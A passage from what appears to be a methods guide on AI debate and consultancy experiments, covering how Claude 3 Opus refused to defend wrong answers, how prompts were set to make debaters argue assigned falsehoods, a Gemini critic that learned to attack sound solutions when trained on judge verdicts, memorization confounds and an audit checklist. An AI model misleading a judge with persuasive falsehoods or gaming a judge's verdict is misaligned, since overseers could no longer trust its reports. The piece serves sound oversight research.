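The second pilot used Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading the judge. The team removed such hints, but on easy questions the model still often refused or switched to the right answer. On harder questions it argued for wrong answers more readily, but the honest debater also made more mistakes. Judges gave the right answer an average probability of 66% when the consultant defended it and 88% when the consultant argued against it, but the averages imply that the 88% figure comes from only two consultants.

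Mathematics creates the same dilemma. A model that can easily solve the price problem has trouble defending the wrong answer, $80, with conviction. If the model is instead given an olympiad problem hard enough to make a wrong answer defensible, the honest side may fail too.

Prompts can help get debaters to argue as well as they can for their assigned answers. Sudhir and colleagues told their debaters that the purpose was to evaluate another model's reasoning, and that holding back would invalidate the experiment. They also suggested looking for an interpretation of the question that made the assigned answer right. They told their consultants instead that the sole goal was to persuade the judge, so part of the gap between the debate and consultancy results could come from the difference in prompts.

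Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to be honest. Open formats avoid interference from honesty training because every solver defends an answer it reached itself, but they test honest mistakes and provide little evidence about deception. Training models on the judge's verdict is the most direct remedy. In the 2026 training experiment, the Gemini critic learned to attack sound solutions without coaxing.

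### Problems the models have seen before

A judge model may have memorized the answer to a problem in its training data and ignore the arguments. This raises its score under every protocol and leaves less room for debate to improve it. If the judge has memorized the answers to a fifth of the problems, a 10-point lead for debate on the rest becomes an 8-point lead overall. This problem is more likely with stronger judges. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* expresses hesitation about replacing the human judges with a model, partly because a better model would more often have the answers already.

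Remembered answers distort the results more when only the critic has them, because an advantage in information can then look like better reasoning. A critic that remembers the answer $75 knows that $80 is wrong before reading the derivation, an advantage over the judge that would disappear on new problems. Memory can also hide errors in a published answer key, because a critic that remembers the official answer may argue for it even when it is wrong.

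GSM8K has been public since 2021, and olympiad problems circulate widely with their solutions, so models may have memorized answers during training. OlymMATH uses problems from printed sources to reduce this risk, but models trained after a set's release may still have seen it. Elasky and colleagues report no test for memorization in their June post, so its effect on their mathematics results is unknown.

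Changing the numbers in a problem is a simple test for memorization. If both percentages in the price problem become 20%, the answer is $80 × 1.2 × 0.8 = $76.80. A judge that does much better on the original problems than on altered versions of similar difficulty is probably remembering answers. The experimenter should run the same test on the critic. Freshly generated logic problems, or competition problems written after the models' training ended, mostly avoid the issue.

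### A checklist

The order matters, because a fault near the top can undo everything below it.

1. Find out whether the key covers only the final answer or the derivation too. If it covers only the answer, have an expert read a random sample of the approved solutions.
2. Audit the key, using a random sample of problems as well as disputed ones from every protocol.
3. Test the judge and the critic separately for remembered answers.
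4. Look for cues that give away wrong options, and check whether prompts differ between protocols in ways that could affect the result.
5. If the experimenter assigned the answers, count refusals and concessions. Check how often consultants defending wrong answers fooled the judge. If they almost never did, the experiment can't show that debate protects against persuasive falsehoods.
6. Get the number of right and wrong solutions that the judge approved under each protocol, and calculate balanced accuracy with a margin of error.
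7. Compare debate with the judge alone or with solution-only judging before comparing it with consultancy.
8. See whether the result survives a second metric and a second judge prompt.
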